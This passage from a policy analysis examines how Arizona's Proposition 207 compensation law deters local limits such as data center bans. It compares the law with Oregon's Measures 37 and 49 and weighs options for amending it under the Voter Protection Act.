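The Luke case most closely resembles a data center moratorium. The county stopped issuing permits because a state law restricted development near the base. Vacant residential lots lost 95 percent of their value, according to Sandefur and Sandefur, and more than 175 owners claimed nearly $20 million. The county might have been able to defend limits on new houses near a military runway as a safety measure, but it lifted the freeze instead. Supporters of Proposition 207 can fairly answer that the freeze was badly designed, since it also blocked solar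 panels and urgent electrical repairs.

Proposition 207 weakened a rule that Flagstaff had already adopted. In July 2021, *Goldwater Hits Flagstaff with $23 Million Bill for Violating Property Rights* (Sandefur, 2021) announced claims on behalf of the owners of more than 50 properties. By October, the city faced about $51 million in claims and had decided to grant waivers. The rule still applied to owners who hadn't filed claims, although the Goldwater Institute warned that thousands more might file.

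Other cities have adopted restrictions and fought the resulting claims. Tucson passed an ordinance in 2007 that made it harder to demolish old buildings, and one developer demanded $12.5 million or permission to tear down more than a dozen. Sandefur and Sandefur report that a judge criticized the city for putting the restriction in its building code to avoid Proposition 207. Tucson then moved it to the zoning code and called it a health and safety measure, but a second judge ruled that the owners were entitled to compensation.

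No one publishes statistics on how many claims Arizona governments receive. Hamilton and Gardner found only 13 reported court cases that cite Proposition 207's section on lost value, compared with 83 for Florida's law. They write that cities pay the full amount demanded "rarely if ever" and routinely grant waivers. But much of their account comes from an interview with Christina Sandefur, whose institute represents owners. Not every claim ends in a waiver, since the motel owner in Holbrook won compensation in 2025.

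Critics and supporters of Proposition 207 agree that it deters regulation. Their agreement makes the claim more believable, though both have a reason to exaggerate the effect, because critics want to show that the law does damage and supporters want to show that it works. Officials may also cite the law as their reason for not passing a rule they never wanted.

The law's largest effect may be impossible to see, because a planner who drops an idea after a private talk with the city attorney leaves no ordinance to study and no claim to count. Tucson's decision against banning data centers is unusual because the public learned about the legal advice behind it. Even a full list of abandoned rules wouldn't show which ones would have done more good than harm. Researchers could learn more by comparing Arizona cities with similar ones in Nevada or New Mexico, and Hamilton and Gardner agree that the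 law's effects need a proper causal study.

The law may also make cities slower to loosen land-use rules. When Tucson legalized casitas, small second homes on a lot, the council set a lower size limit than it had considered. Some members cited Proposition 207, because reducing a higher limit later could be expensive. A council unsure about data centers has the same reason not to allow them by right. Still, Hamilton and Gardner note that Arizona has greatly expanded building rights since 2006, including through three state housing laws in 2024.

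### Oregon's experience

Oregon voters passed a similar law, Measure 37, in 2004, with more than 60 percent of the vote. Unlike Arizona's law, it covered rules that already existed, including decades-old limits on building on farms and forests. In three years, owners filed nearly 7,000 claims worth more than $17 billion, according to Hamilton and Gardner. Sandefur and Sandefur put the total above $19 billion.

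Governments couldn't pay sums like that. Sparks found that they had paid no claims by January 2006 and had granted waivers instead. In the Willamette Valley, the state's main farming region, about 93 percent of the land under claim was in farm or forest zones. People expected the claims to produce more than 30,000 homes. A Sightline Institute report on seven communities examined whether the measure had undermined the property rights it was supposed to protect.

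In 2007, Oregon voters approved Measure 49, which narrowed the state's law. It canceled the earlier waivers and instead let successful claimants build a set number of homes, according to the State of Oregon. It also excluded commercial and industrial uses, so a landowner who lost the right to build a data center there would presumably have no claim. In *The Augean Stables*, Sullivan and Bragar (2010) saw Measure 49 as correcting "egregious outcomes". Hamilton and Gardner think it left owners with almost nothing. They cite a 2020 ruling that a city hadn't restricted the "use" of a lot by cutting the maximum house size from 1,200 to 462 square feet.

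Arizona is unlikely to see as many claims as Oregon, because its law doesn't cover rules from before December 2006. But the eleven Phoenix data center demands average $68 million, compared with about $2.4 million for Oregon's claims. Oregon voters changed their minds once they saw what the waivers might do to farmland. Arizonans might do the same if waivers brought unpopular data centers to their neighborhoods.

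### How Arizona could change the law

The new Democratic majorities can't repeal Proposition 207. Under the Voter Protection Act, the legislature may amend a law approved by voters only if the change furthers the law's purpose and three-fourths of each chamber agrees, which is 23 of the 30 senators and 45 of the 60 representatives. Even a unanimous legislature couldn't exempt data center rules from compensation, because that would work against the law's purpose of protecting property owners. A separate statute with the same effect would have the same problem.

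State Senator John Kavanagh's *SB 1252* (2018) is an example of an amendment that might qualify. It would have paused the three-year limit while a government considered a demand. Because this helped owners, there was a good argument that the bill furthered the Act's purpose, but it did not become law.

An amendment giving governments more time to answer owners' demands would be harder to justify. The conservative group ALEC, which writes model bills for state legislators, approved a near copy of Arizona's law in January 2007. Its *Regulatory Costs Fairness Act* gives governments 180 days to answer a demand, compared with 90 in Arizona. A small town like Marana might welcome the extra time, but owners would wait longer for their money.

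A faster way to pay claims would have a better chance of being adopted, since it would help both owners and cities. Hamilton and Gardner suggest a simpler process for deciding how much a government owes. The legislature could also set aside money for claims without amending the Act.

Any change that weakened owners' rights would have to go to the voters. The legislature can put a measure on the ballot by a simple majority in each chamber, and the governor can't veto it. Citizens can also propose one, but they have recently needed about 250,000 signatures. Since 2022, a citizens' initiative has been limited to one subject, and a measure that enacts a tax has needed 60 percent of the vote, according to Arizona State University's *The Arizona Constitution*. The 60 percent requirement would make it harder to pay for claims with a new tax on data centers.

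Voters could exclude industrial uses from the law, as Oregon did, or require a minimum loss in land value before an owner can claim compensation. On the $40 million parcel, a ban costs the owner 37.5 percent of the land's value, and a permit requirement with an even chance of approval costs about 21 percent. A 25 percent minimum, like the one in Texas, would rule out a claim over the permit requirement but not one over the ban. Mississippi's 40 percent minimum would rule out both. But at the Avondale prices, a ban takes away about 60 percent of the land's value, so the owner could still claim under either minimum.

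Between the November 2026 election and early December, no one appears to have publicly proposed amending Proposition 207. Boan described the statewide pause as the Democrats' first major policy goal. Without a special election, voters couldn't change the law until November 2028, after the main deadlines for suing over Marana's 2024 rules and Phoenix's 2025 rules have passed. Owners who had sued by then would argue that voters couldn't cancel compensation the government already owed them.
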